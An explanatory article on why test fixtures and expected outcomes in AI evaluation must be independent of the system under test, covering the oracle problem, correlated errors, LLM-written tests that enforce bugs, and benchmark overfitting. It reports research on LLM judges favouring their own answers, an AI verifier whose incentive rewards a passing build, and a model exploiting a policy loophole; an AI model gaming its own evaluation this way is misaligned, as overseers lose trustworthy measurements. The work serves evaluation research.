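# Independent test fixtures and expected outcomes in the evaluation of AI systems

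## What are test fixtures and expected outcomes, and what makes them independent?

To evaluate an AI system, someone prepares a situation, lets the system act in it, and compares what it did with what it should have done. The resulting scores appear in research papers and on leaderboards. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) notes that decisions to deploy a system are also increasingly based on them.

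A *test fixture* is the situation prepared before the system runs: the input, plus any files, database contents, tools and simulated users that the system will encounter. The *expected outcome* is the answer, action or end state that counts as correct for that fixture. It must also be set before the run, without consulting the system's output. If both come from the system under test or the people who built it, they can contain the same mistakes as the system. A high score then shows that the system agrees with its tests, but not that it is correct.

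### A refund that should have gone through

Suppose a shop handles refund requests with an AI agent, a language model that can take actions as well as write text. This agent can look up orders and issue refunds. The shop's rule is "refund within 30 days of delivery", but the agent's builder misreads this as 30 days from the order and writes that into the agent's instructions.

The *system under test* consists of the model, its instructions, its tools, and the *scaffold*, which is the code that passes inputs to the model and carries out its tool calls. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, treats the model and scaffold as one object because evaluating an agent means evaluating both.

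Her fixture contains a database with one order, placed on 1 March and delivered on 6 March. The clock is set to 2 April. A second language model plays a customer who asks for a refund. The request comes 32 days after the order and 27 days after delivery, so the shop owes the customer the refund. But the builder, working from her own reading, records a refusal as the expected outcome.

Software called the *evaluation harness* then sets up the fixture, starts the agent and stores a *transcript*, the complete record of messages, tool calls, tool results and the final answer. One attempt at one fixture is a *run*. (Anthropic's guide calls it a trial, and uses "task" for a fixture together with its success criteria.) A *grader*, which can be code, a model or a person, then compares the run with the expected outcome and returns a verdict. Here the grader is a few lines of code that check the refunds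 table, find no refund and return a pass. Checking the table is good practice because an agent's words are poor evidence of what it did. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

The agent refuses, as the builder expected, so the test passes. The harness worked correctly, but the customer still doesn't get the money.

Adding more fixtures to the *evaluation suite*, the set of fixtures that together measure one ability, may not help. For this order, the builder's reading allows refunds up to 31 March and the shop's rule allows them up to 5 April. Only a request made from 1 to 5 April can distinguish the two readings, because both give the same outcome on any other date. If every order in the suite arrived on the day of purchase, even a thousand fixtures with correct expected outcomes would all pass without exposing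 the misreading. For this reason, the survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) calls for suites that distinguish plausible but incompatible interpretations of a requirement.

### The oracle problem

Software testers met this difficulty long before language models. They call the grader a *test oracle*, a term that William Howden introduced in 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines it as a procedure that distinguishes the correct from the incorrect behaviours of the system under test. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting such a procedure, since the correct output has to be determined by something other than the program being tested. By the time of the survey, researchers had spent nearly four decades automating the production of test inputs, but that work does not determine which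 outputs are correct. The problem is most extreme for programs that people write because they do not know the answer.

The survey's formal version separates two ways a grader can be wrong. Let *a* be a record of what a tester did to the system and then observed. Let G be the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right verdict, and let D be the tester's actual oracle. D is *sound* if D(a) implies G(a), so that everything it accepts is correct. It is *complete* if G(a) implies D(a), so that it accepts everything correct. The builder's single wrong expected outcome breaks both conditions, because her grader accepts the incorrect refusal and would reject an agent that issued the refund.

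Barr and colleagues add that nobody can know G except in trivial cases. A real grader therefore has to base its verdicts on something else. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which language models write or act as oracles, and sorts them by the source used to justify a verdict. It identifies seven sources, including a written specification, the existing code, a separate implementation, a person's criteria and the model's own background knowledge. In just over half of the studies, verdicts are reached without a specification.

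Two identical checks can come from different sources. "No refund in the table" is the same line of code whether it encodes the shop's policy or the builder's recollection of it. Mughal and Bilal say that their ranking of sources is a conceptual claim and that they did not measure error rates. A defective specification can be a worse guide than a well-checked program. Their question is still worth asking about any expected outcome, and for the refusal on 2 April, the builder could cite only her own understanding.

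### Independence as unrelated errors

Test fixtures and expected outcomes are independent, in the sense that matters for the score, when their errors are unrelated to the system's errors. Having a different person, company or model produce them is a means to that independence.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Take a suite where each fixture has two possible answers, refund or refuse. Let *s* be the share of fixtures on which the system is wrong, *e* the share on which the expected outcome is wrong, and *b* the share on which both are wrong. With only two answers, two wrong answers always match, so

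pass rate = 1 − s − e + 2b.

In an invented example, the system is wrong on 10% of fixtures and the expected outcomes are wrong on 5%. If the errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 10% × 5%, or 0.5%, of fixtures. Even if the wrong answers match on all of those, the measured pass rate is 86%, below the true 90%. If instead every wrong expected outcome matches a mistake by the system, both are wrong on 5% of fixtures and the measured pass rate is 95%.

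The expected outcomes are equally good in both cases. Unrelated errors made this system look slightly worse than it is. It failed 14 of every 100 fixtures, and on average 4.5 of those failures came from faulty expected outcomes, which a person can find and fix by looking into the failures. Shared errors made the system look better than it is. The five remaining failures are all genuine, and the five wrong passes look like any other pass, so there is no failure to prompt anyone to look into them.

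Independence in this sense is a matter of degree and is hard to judge from outside. An organisation chart is evidence about it, but two people who have never met can still make the same mistake, such as forgetting that a delivery may take a week. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately developed versions of a program failed in correlated ways.

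### What a test can share with the system

Errors in a test and errors in the system it evaluates become related through something the two have in common. Four possible shared sources are treated separately here because removing one does not remove the others.

The most obvious source of dependence is a shared **author**. According to Barr and colleagues, Alan Turing was the first to see a need to separate the tester from the developer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) states that a test suite from the process that wrote the code "inherits the author's assumptions". This holds whether the author is a person or a model. Sion and April describe how a builder can implement a rule correctly but test only the cases that came to mind, so that a later change breaks the untested cases without any test failing. They also warn that handing the tests to a second AI agent helps only if that agent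 does not pick up the builder's interpretation, for instance by reading the builder's code or notes. Even then, two agents that run on the same model share training data and may share its blind spots.

Even if the shop brings in a separate tester, she and the builder may make the same mistake without copying each other because they share a **source document**. If both work from an internal summary that says "30-day refunds", both may count from the order. Anthropic's guide says that two engineers can read one specification differently, and that writing an evaluation suite resolves the ambiguity. The suite does fix one reading, but somebody has to ask the shop whether it is the reading the shop intended. The survey of test-driven approaches says that a method should state which source of authority resolves a disagreement, and it cautions against treating agreement between models as ground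 truth. The system and the test can't simply use different documents, because both have to follow the same policy. The practical aim is therefore to get the tester as close as possible to the original wording and to whoever decides what it means.

A tester with the right document can still go wrong through **access to the system's outputs**. At its simplest, the tester runs the agent, sees a refusal, and saves it as the expected outcome. Established tools for conventional software do this on purpose. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) gives the examples of EvoSuite and Randoop, which generate tests that assert whatever the program currently does, and so assume that the code is correct. This is a sensible way to notice when a later version changes, but it cannot find a bug that is already there. The same paper cites evidence that language models asked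 to write expected outcomes also tend to record actual behaviour instead of intended behaviour. More subtly, a person may read the agent's polite explanation that 32 days have passed, find it reasonable, and never open the policy. Under Sion and April's remedy, the verifier writes and freezes a first set of tests from the specification before seeing the implementation, and only then reads the code to add more.

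The last threat to independence is an **interest in the result**, which can bias even a tester who understands the rule. A tester whose bonus depends on the launch date may decide that requests between 1 and 5 April are an edge case and leave them out. NASA's software engineering handbook says that development teams cannot be completely objective about their own work, and that even an in-house assurance team is still part of the team. An AI verifier can have the builder's incentive too, if its training or instructions reward it for a passing build. An outside evaluator with no interest in the result can still work from the same source document as the builder and repeat the builder's mistake in good faith, so outside evaluators should not be assumed to be independent in every respect.

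### The older engineering form

Engineers of critical systems wrote rules for independent verification decades ago. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that issues technical standards, has published editions of its standard 1012 on verification and validation since 1986. The current edition, published in August 2025, covers whole systems and hardware as well as software (IEEE, 2025). The 2004 edition, *Standard for Software Verification and Validation*, defines independent verification by three parameters (IEEE, 2005).

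*Technical independence* means that the verifiers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. They also use their own test tools or, where that would cost too much, check the shared tools for errors that could mask errors in the product. *Managerial independence* means that a separate organisation chooses what to test, how and when, and can report its findings without the developers' approval. *Financial independence* means that the developers don't control the budget, so they can't stop an investigation by diverting its funds.

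Real arrangements often have some of these and lack others. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter of a report on the Space Shuttle's software, describes a safety office at the Johnson Space Center that was managerially independent of the Shuttle program because it reported directly to the centre's director, but that got part of its money for this work from the program. The 2004 standard lists five common forms, from "classical", which has all three parameters in full, to "embedded", in which the verifiers work beside the developers and have almost no independence. It associates the classical form with systems whose failure could cost lives. According to the standard, when a developer's own staff check its work, they can miss errors because they use the same assumptions that hid those errors from the developers.

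Independence can delay feedback. The National Academies' chapter reports that, in the US Air Force's experience, the further the verifiers are from the daily work, the longer their findings take to reach the people who could act on them.

Of the four kinds of sharing, technical independence mainly addresses a shared author, and managerial and financial independence mainly address a shared interest in the result. None of the three removes a shared source document. The standard deals with that separately by having verifiers check the requirements themselves, and check whether the product meets the user's needs as well as the written requirements. A verifier who follows it would have to ask the shop what the "30 days" is counted from.

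Sion and April apply the three parameters to AI agents. A technically independent verifier does not receive the builder's conversation or reasoning, and may run on a different model. The builder's control loop cannot configure or shut down a managerially independent verifier. They replace financial independence with independence of incentive.

### What changes when the system is an AI

A conventional refund program gives one output for one input, so the tester can write that output down. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) argues that correctness for agents is often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that many different responses are acceptable, and which ones may depend on the user and the context. The refund agent might pay at once, or ask for an order number first. Testers usually handle this by grading the end state. τ-bench, a widely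 used benchmark of customer-service agents, compares the final database with the one that a *reference solution* (a worked solution known to be correct) would have produced. According to Chen, it also requires certain strings in the agent's replies. The agent doesn't have to follow a fixed script, but somebody still has to decide which end states count as correct.

Those decisions can be contested. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem in τ2-bench, the successor of τ-bench, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic says the model's solution was better for the user. It may be right, but it is judging its own model, and an airline might see the loophole differently.

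The same agent can also pass a fixture in one run and fail it in the next, even if nothing has changed. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Repeated runs help to estimate such rates, but they don't correct a wrong expected outcome. If the builder's agent refuses nine times in ten and grants the refund once, her grader marks the one correct run as the failure, and she may well change the agent so that it always refuses. Even a correct end state can result from faulty reasoning. On 20 April the agent is right to refuse, but it may do so because it counted 50 days from the order, and only the transcript would show that.

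Finally, parts of the test are now models themselves. Chen treats the model that plays the customer as a generator of test input, so part of the fixture is created during the run. A simulated customer who mentions the order date and never the delivery may nudge the agent towards the builder's reading. The grader may also be a model, and Mughal and Bilal stress that "LLM as a judge" describes how a verdict is produced and is no reason to trust it. A model that grades with the shop's policy in front of it can check the agent's answer against a specification. If it has only the builder's summary, it inherits her mistake, and if it has no document at all, it relies on what it learned in training about refunds in general. Using the same model or close relatives as grader and agent adds a further complication, since language models tend to score their own writing more favourably than human annotators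 do.

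## How does one mistake end up in both the system and its tests?

How often the system and the expected outcome share an error depends on how often each is wrong and how strongly their errors are correlated.

Let *p* be the probability that the system misreads the rule behind a fixture, and *q* the probability that the expected outcome rests on that misreading. Score each as 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. The two scores have variances p(1 − p) and q(1 − q). Their correlation ρ is the amount by which the chance of a joint error exceeds pq, divided by the square root of the product of the variances. Rearranging that definition gives

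P(both wrong) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

Suppose the system and the expected outcomes are each wrong on 10% of fixtures. If their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), they coincide on 1% of fixtures, and the suite catches 90% of system errors. At ρ = 0.6, they coincide on 6.4% of fixtures, and the suite catches only 36%. In the table below, a false alarm is a fixture on which the system is right and the expected outcome is wrong.

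| ρ | Both wrong | System errors caught, of 10 | False alarms | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9 | 9% | 82% |
| 0.44 | 5% | 5 | 5% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 3.6 | 3.6% | 92.8% |

In the middle row, the reported pass rate matches the system's true pass rate of 90%, so nobody could tell from the score that the suite misses half of the system's errors and that half of the reported failures are false.

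More care in building both the system and its tests reduces errors, but does little to help the suite catch those that remain. When the system and the tests have the same error rate p, the suite catches a share (1 − p)(1 − ρ) of the system's errors. If both rates are halved to 5% and ρ stays at 0.6, the suite still catches only 38% of the system's remaining errors. A much less careful tester, who gets 30% of expected outcomes wrong but whose errors are unrelated to the system's, would catch 70%, but would also raise false alarms on more than a quarter of the fixtures.

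The formula assumes that the rule can be misread in only one way, so two wrong answers always match. But if the builder counts a refund period from the order date and the tester counts it in working days, their answers will sometimes differ and the test will catch the builder's mistake. If wrong answers match only half the time, the suite at ρ = 0.6 misses 3.2 of every ten system errors instead of 6.4. The formula therefore gives the worst case for a given ρ.

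### Programs written apart

The best-known test of whether separate authors make different mistakes dates from 1986. Engineers had proposed making critical software reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a vote among their outputs decides the result. The method is as reliable as the theory predicts only if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. From the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a routine that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, without communicating about the work. Knight and Leveson accepted a version only if it handled 200 test inputs correctly, then ran it on a million more.

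Each program was extremely reliable on its own, and six of them never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if their failures were unrelated. When one program's output is used as the expected outcome for another, and both fail in the same way on an input, comparing their outputs won't reveal the error.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Eckhardt and Lee showing that independence cannot be assumed as a matter of principle. If a randomly chosen author gets input x wrong with probability θ(x), two authors working separately both get it wrong with probability θ(x)². The average of θ² over all inputs equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ, so joint errors exceed the product of the error rates whenever some inputs are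 harder than others. Suppose nobody errs on four fifths of the fixtures, and each author errs half the time on the remaining fifth. Each author is then wrong on 10% of fixtures, and both are wrong on 5%. The correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.44, as in the middle row of the table.

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 candidates, gave each the original specification, and kept the 48 programs that passed the 200-input screen. On 429 of a million random inputs, two or more programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The shared failures came from a few bugs that recurred across agents and languages. The paper traces most of these bugs to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous.

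Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average and a voting group of three on 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios did not fail at all. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the method is useful, which seems fair. But if the programs' failures had been unrelated and just as frequent, the average trio would have failed on fewer than one of the million inputs, so a calculation that assumes independence can be far off. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could justify assuming independence for life-critical software, because the failure rates are too low to measure.

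### Tests written from the code they test

The students of 1986 at least never saw one another's work. A tester who reads the code before writing the tests loses that protection, and language models that write tests usually read the code first.

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, measured how much the code shown to a model affects its judgement of what is correct. They took tests from 24 open-source Java projects. Each test ended in a correct assertion, the line that states the expected result. They also made faulty copies of the code under test with small automatic edits. Then they asked four models whether the assertion was correct, showing either the correct code or a faulty copy. The right answer was always yes, since the intended behaviour had not changed. Every model answered yes less often when shown faulty code, with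 drops of 6 to 16 percentage points across twelve combinations of model and prompt. DeepSeek V3, for example, accepted 55% of correct assertions when shown the whole correct class and 39% when the class contained a fault.

The drop is harder to interpret because the models were poor judges even when the code was correct, with three of the four accepting only 39% to 60% of correct assertions. The models are also old (they include GPT-3.5-turbo), so their acceptance rates are weak evidence about current systems.

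A second experiment in the same paper suggests that models infer the intended behaviour partly from names. The experiment replaced informative names, such as "shouldThrowForExistingPath", with "test0" and "var0" in 1,000 tests written by developers, and accuracy fell by up to 15 points. A descriptive name gives the model useful information about what the code should do, but if the person who wrote the code also chose the names, that information comes from the same person who introduced the bug.

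A follow-up, *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), counted the bugs that get through as a result. Five newer models attempted short programming tasks from three public benchmarks, ten times per task. From the programs that ran but gave wrong results, the study discarded those that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, then selected the one that failed the fewest for each task. Models then wrote tests for these programs under different conditions. A test counted as catching the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's reference solution.

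Models that wrote tests from the task description alone caught 25% of the faults. The rate fell to about 14% when the session already contained the faulty program, as happens when a developer asks an assistant for code and then for tests. The drop ranged from 8 to 18 percentage points across the five models and was statistically significant for each.

Giving the model the description as well as the code added only 1.9 points on average over the code alone, a gain that could be due to chance. Models seem to mostly ignore the description when they can see an implementation. The researchers also tried prompting the model to summarise the code, reason step by step, or question its own tests before finishing, but all three techniques scored 13 to 16 points below the description alone. With self-questioning, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests but caught fewer faults. Even a deliberately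 vague description without the code scored 11 to 14 points higher than a full description with the code on the one benchmark where the researchers tried it.

The study also separates a bad fixture from a bad expected outcome. A test *triggers* a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from the reference solution, whatever result the assertion expects. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults but caught the most. Models that had seen the code evidently chose inputs that triggered the fault, then wrote assertions that expected the wrong result. This explanation is an inference from the totals, because Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the assertions one by one, though I can't easily see another that fits. The share of code lines that the tests execute, which is the usual measure of thoroughness, was above 90% for every model in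 nearly every condition, so it did not reveal the difference in faults caught.

Even the highest rate was only 25%, partly because the researchers picked faults that are hard to find. The rate may also be low because a tester in a fresh session, although it can't see the code, is still a language model with much the same training as the model that wrote the program. The study's design does not separate these two causes.

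### What happens to such a test later

A test that expects faulty behaviour passes when it is added, so it does no visible harm at first. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* examined what happens later, using 145 pull requests (sets of changes that developers propose and merge) from three large Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. The study automatically edited the changed code to make 60,780 faulty variants, and kept a variant only if the project's own tests missed the fault and a model could write a test that caught it. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests from the faulty version, without access to the correct one, and every test ran on both.

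| Result on faulty code | Result on correct code | Effect of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | Enforces the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fail | Pass | Reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Pass | Pass | Cannot tell the versions apart | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fail | Fail | Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy example, the injected fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call with default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that passes only if the call raises that error. Anyone who later fixes the check will see the test fail and will have to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong.

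The procedure partly explains the ratio between the first two rows, which is between 3.5 and 6.5 to one. As existing tools do, the model revised each test until it passed on the faulty code, for up to six turns. A test that passes on faulty code cannot reveal the fault. The few revealing tests are those that still failed when the turns ran out, and an ordinary tool would have discarded them. The share of enforcing tests among those that passed on the faulty code depends less on this rule, and these passing tests are the ones a developer would receive. Calculated from the study's counts, that share is 11% in Qiskit, 21% in SciPy and 29% in pandas.

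The study then followed 2,480 pairs of a fault and the test that enforced it through up to 49 later pull requests. At the end, between 83% and 91% of the tests still enforced their fault. Nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code, and almost none began to detect the fault. These figures don't measure how long real bugs survive, because the experiment put the same fault back into each later version of the code. They do show that ordinary development almost never corrects a wrong expected outcome. Tests that the projects' developers wrote later would have exposed the fault in 36% of the SciPy pairs, but only 6% of the Qiskit pairs and 8% of the pandas pairs.

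The faults were artificial, and one fairly small model wrote all the tests. The paper leaves open whether a stronger model would do better. It might notice more faults, or it might be better at following the instruction to make the test pass.

### Ten real bugs that seem to point the other way

Ma and Eistv (2026) report in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* that expected outcomes from language models agree more with the requirement the models are given than with the code. For each of ten real bugs in one Java library, they studied the developers' fix and wrote a plain-language requirement describing the corrected behaviour. They gave five models this requirement and the bare outline of a method, and each model wrote a program to return the expected output for any input. Ma and Eistv then compared these outputs with a reference they had written themselves and with the library's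 outputs.

DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the reference on 88.9% of test cases and with the library on 85.9%. Llama-3, Qwen-3 and Mistral-7B also agreed more often with the reference, by two to three percentage points. Gemma-3n agreed very slightly more often with the library.

Those gaps are less trivial than they look, because the reference and the library agreed on 95.8% of cases, so no model evaluated on all ten bugs could have shown a gap of more than 4.2 points. Where the two differed, DeepSeek-V3 mostly matched the requirement. But ten bugs from one library provide very few such cases, and the paper describes the study as a pilot.

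More importantly, the models never saw the code. They could agree with it only through the requirement or by recalling the library from training, so the setup made a lean towards the requirement almost certain. The result does not conflict with the Konstantinou studies, because in both lines of work the models follow whatever they are shown. The 25% condition of the 2026 experiment has the same setup as Ma and Eistv's. Some requirements were also much harder than others for all five models, and this uneven difficulty is what makes separate authors fail together. Every model got the time-zone bug completely right, but none coped with a rule for choosing a number type by counting digits.

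The materials used in these experiments can have the same weakness as the tests they examine. Ma and Eistv derived the requirement, the reference and the test cases from the same bug fixes, so if they misread a fix, the mistake may appear in all three, and an oracle that got the behaviour right would score lower. The study of pull requests counted only faults that a model could write a test for, which probably makes the share of revealing tests too high, as the paper acknowledges. The problem is worst when people who propose a testing method also invent the faults it has to find, because they can plant only the mistakes they think of, and they designed the method with those same mistakes in mind. Bugs from a project's history are better, although somebody still has to choose which ones to include.

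### A model that writes or grades its own test

Developers now also use a language model to produce whole benchmarks, sometimes to compare that same model with others. The model can then gain an advantage in three ways. It may write questions with subjects and phrasing it handles well, so that they miss its weaknesses. It may record its own mistakes as reference answers, which is the joint error of the formula with ρ close to 1. If it also grades the answers, it may give higher scores to those that resemble its own.

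A model's high score on its own benchmark does not prove any of this, since the model may simply be good. A crossed design can separate the two explanations. In an invented example, models A and B each write a test, and each model takes both tests. On A's test, A scores 80 and B scores 72, so A leads by 8 points. On B's test, A scores 70 and B scores 74, so A trails by 4. If both models gain equally from taking their own test, that gain is 6 points and A's real lead is 2. To find out which of the three routes produces the 6 points, the experimenter changes one part at a time, for instance by keeping A's questions and having people write the reference answers.

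In *Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-generated Translation Benchmarks* (2025), Xu and colleagues studied benchmarks where models wrote the texts for translation and also scored the results. The texts and the scoring each favoured the model that had produced them, and together they favoured it more than either did alone. Part of the advantage came from a lack of variety in the generated texts.

The same ambiguity is sharper for graders. A judge that gives its own answers the highest marks may be biased, or its answers may be the best. One solution is to use a separate assessment of quality. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou and colleagues, also 2025) does this with more than 5,000 answers rated by human experts and nine models as judges. Its statistical method estimates how much higher a judge scores its own answers than other models' answers that the humans rated equally good, after allowing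 for how generous that judge is in general. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both favoured themselves by this measure. They also favoured other models from the same developer, which *Play Favorites* calls family bias. The estimate depends on the quality of the human ratings, because if the experts undervalue something that the judge rightly rewards, the difference will look like favouritism.

The other solution is to use questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, also from 2025, used such questions to separate legitimate self-preference, where the judge prefers its own correct answer, from harmful self-preference, where it prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one. Stronger models were better judges overall, and much of their self-preference was legitimate. But harmful self-preference remained when the judge had got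 the problem wrong itself. These cases matter most for an evaluation, because the system needs correcting and the grader makes the same mistake.

### Another vendor's model makes many of the same mistakes

An obvious precaution against family bias is to use a tester or judge from a different company. This removes a judge's preference for its own writing but only some of the shared errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. So the assumption of a single possible misreading, which looked like a worst case, is not very far from how models behave on such questions. Models from the same provider had more errors in common, but larger and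 more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across providers. If that trend has continued, using a second provider gives less protection as models improve.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found something similar for programs. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 contest problems in five programming languages. For pairs of programs, the researchers compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected if their failures were unrelated. For example, if two programs each fail 10 of 100 tests, unrelated failures would overlap on one test on average (10 × 10 / 100). Programs from different models overlapped less than programs from the same model, but still far more than expected for unrelated failures.

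Uneven difficulty must account for some of that overlap, because the calculation treats all tests as equally hard. The researchers reduced this problem by analysing ordinary inputs and edge cases separately. Whether the cause is shared training or a hard question hardly matters to someone choosing a tester, because the test misses the error either way. Ambiguity is a less likely explanation here than in the missile experiments, because the contest problems precisely specify one correct behaviour.

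The study also measured the benefit of diversity. When five programs voted, the average share of problems solved completely rose from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain possible if their failures had been unrelated. Groups drawn from a single model achieved less than 30% of that possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of programming language or prompt. Nogueira and colleagues also read the faulty programs and found that even those failing different tests often had the same underlying fault, so counting shared failures can understate how much two models have in common.

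## What happens to a suite once builders tune or train on it?

A suite can give a misleading score even when every expected outcome in it is correct. Suppose the builder of the refund agent has asked the shop what its rule means, and now has 200 fixtures with the right answers. If she runs them once, on an agent she built without looking at them, the score is a fair estimate of how often the agent succeeds. But to improve the agent, she changes the instructions, runs the suite again and keeps whatever raises the score. The agent now depends on those 200 fixtures and their particular mix of easy and hard requests. As a result, the score on the suite rises by more than the success rate on new requests, which is called *overfitting*.

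### Picking the best of 20

Suppose the agent's true success rate is 70%. The 200 fixtures are only a sample of all possible requests, so the measured rate varies from one such suite to another, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. The builder writes 20 versions of the instructions, all equally good. By luck, some score above 70% and others below, and she picks the highest. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 20 averages 1.87 standard errors above zero, so the version she picks scores about 76% on this suite and about 70% on a fresh one.

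Versions of one agent are not really unrelated, because they run on the same model and find the same fixtures hard. The luck they share raises or lowers all 20 scores alike, so it can't favour one version over another. If their errors have correlation ρ, the expected inflation is

1.87 × 3.2 × √(1 − ρ),

which is 4.3 points at ρ = 0.5. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports this effect in image classification, where the similarity of the models lets a test set last longer. Shared errors hide mistakes when the system shares them with the expected outcomes, but they reduce overfitting when competing versions share them with each other.

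The table gives the inflation in points when all versions have a true success rate of 70%.

| Versions tried | 200 fixtures, unrelated errors | 200 fixtures, ρ = 0.5 | 10,000 fixtures, unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 5.7 | 1.1 |

The size of the suite affects inflation much more than the number of attempts does. Trying 100 versions instead of 20 adds about two points, while using a suite of 10,000 fixtures removes about five.

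It is still reasonable to pick the top scorer. If the versions' true success rates also vary, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, the best of 20 will score about 8.6 points above the average, and about half of that advantage will be real. The builder gets an agent that scores about 79% but has a true success rate of about 74%. She would be wrong to report the score she used to choose it.

### Reading the results and trying again

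Builders rarely write all their versions in advance. They read the failures and use each result to shape the next version, which is called *adaptive* reuse. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses a simulation to show how much worse this can be than writing every version in advance.

In one simulation, each example has 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method can predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. An analyst has 10,000 examples for training and another 10,000 as a *holdout*, a set reserved for testing. She finds attributes that correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, keeps the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and combines them into one classifier. The classifier's accuracy is over 63% on the holdout but 50% on fresh data.

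That is 13 points of inflation on a test set of 10,000 examples, where picking the best of 100 finished classifiers would add little more than one point. The inflation is larger because the analyst added up 500 small gains due to luck instead of picking one lucky classifier. A builder does much the same if she adds a line to the agent's instructions for each failed fixture and keeps every line that raises the score.

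Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout as a remedy. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, controls the builder's access to the holdout. With the refund agent, the builder could study one suite freely, while a second suite of the same kind would stay hidden.

1. The builder submits a version of the agent, and the program computes its success rate on both suites.
2. The program compares the difference between the two rates with a threshold, for example 4 points. It adds random noise to the threshold and to each comparison.
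3. If the difference is below the threshold, the program returns the rate on the open suite. The builder already knew that number, so she learns only that the two suites roughly agree.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, the version has probably overfitted the open suite. The program returns the rate on the hidden suite, with noise added, and subtracts one from a budget set in advance.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

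The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. If the noise on a returned rate has scale σ, the noise on the threshold has scale 2σ and the noise on each comparison has scale 4σ. The program draws new threshold noise each time it deducts from the budget.

The method borrows from differential privacy, a way of releasing statistics so that no single record has much effect on the published results. If the answers hardly depend on any one fixture, the builder can't use them to fit the agent to particular fixtures. In the simulation, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting the holdout. When Dwork and colleagues planted a weak real signal in 20 of the attributes, the analyst could still find it.

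In theory, the number of questions the builder can ask grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. But to guarantee scores within 10 points for 20 versions, with 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 1.1 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues did not intend its constants for direct use, and their simulation worked with 10,000 examples. Still, 200 fixtures are too few, because chance alone would put the scores on two suites of that size more than 4 points apart in 38% of comparisons, and the builder would use up her budget on noise.

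*The Ladder* (2015), by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, offers a related method for competition leaderboards that also limits what each submission reveals. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found a weakness in the method that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small. A team with a few hundred fixtures can still apply the principle by rarely consulting its hidden suite and getting back as little as a pass or fail for each release candidate.

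### Less overfitting than feared

Researchers who looked for adaptive overfitting in well-known benchmarks found surprisingly little. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-classification benchmarks that the field had tuned against for almost ten years. They used new images from the same sources and the original labelling procedure. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

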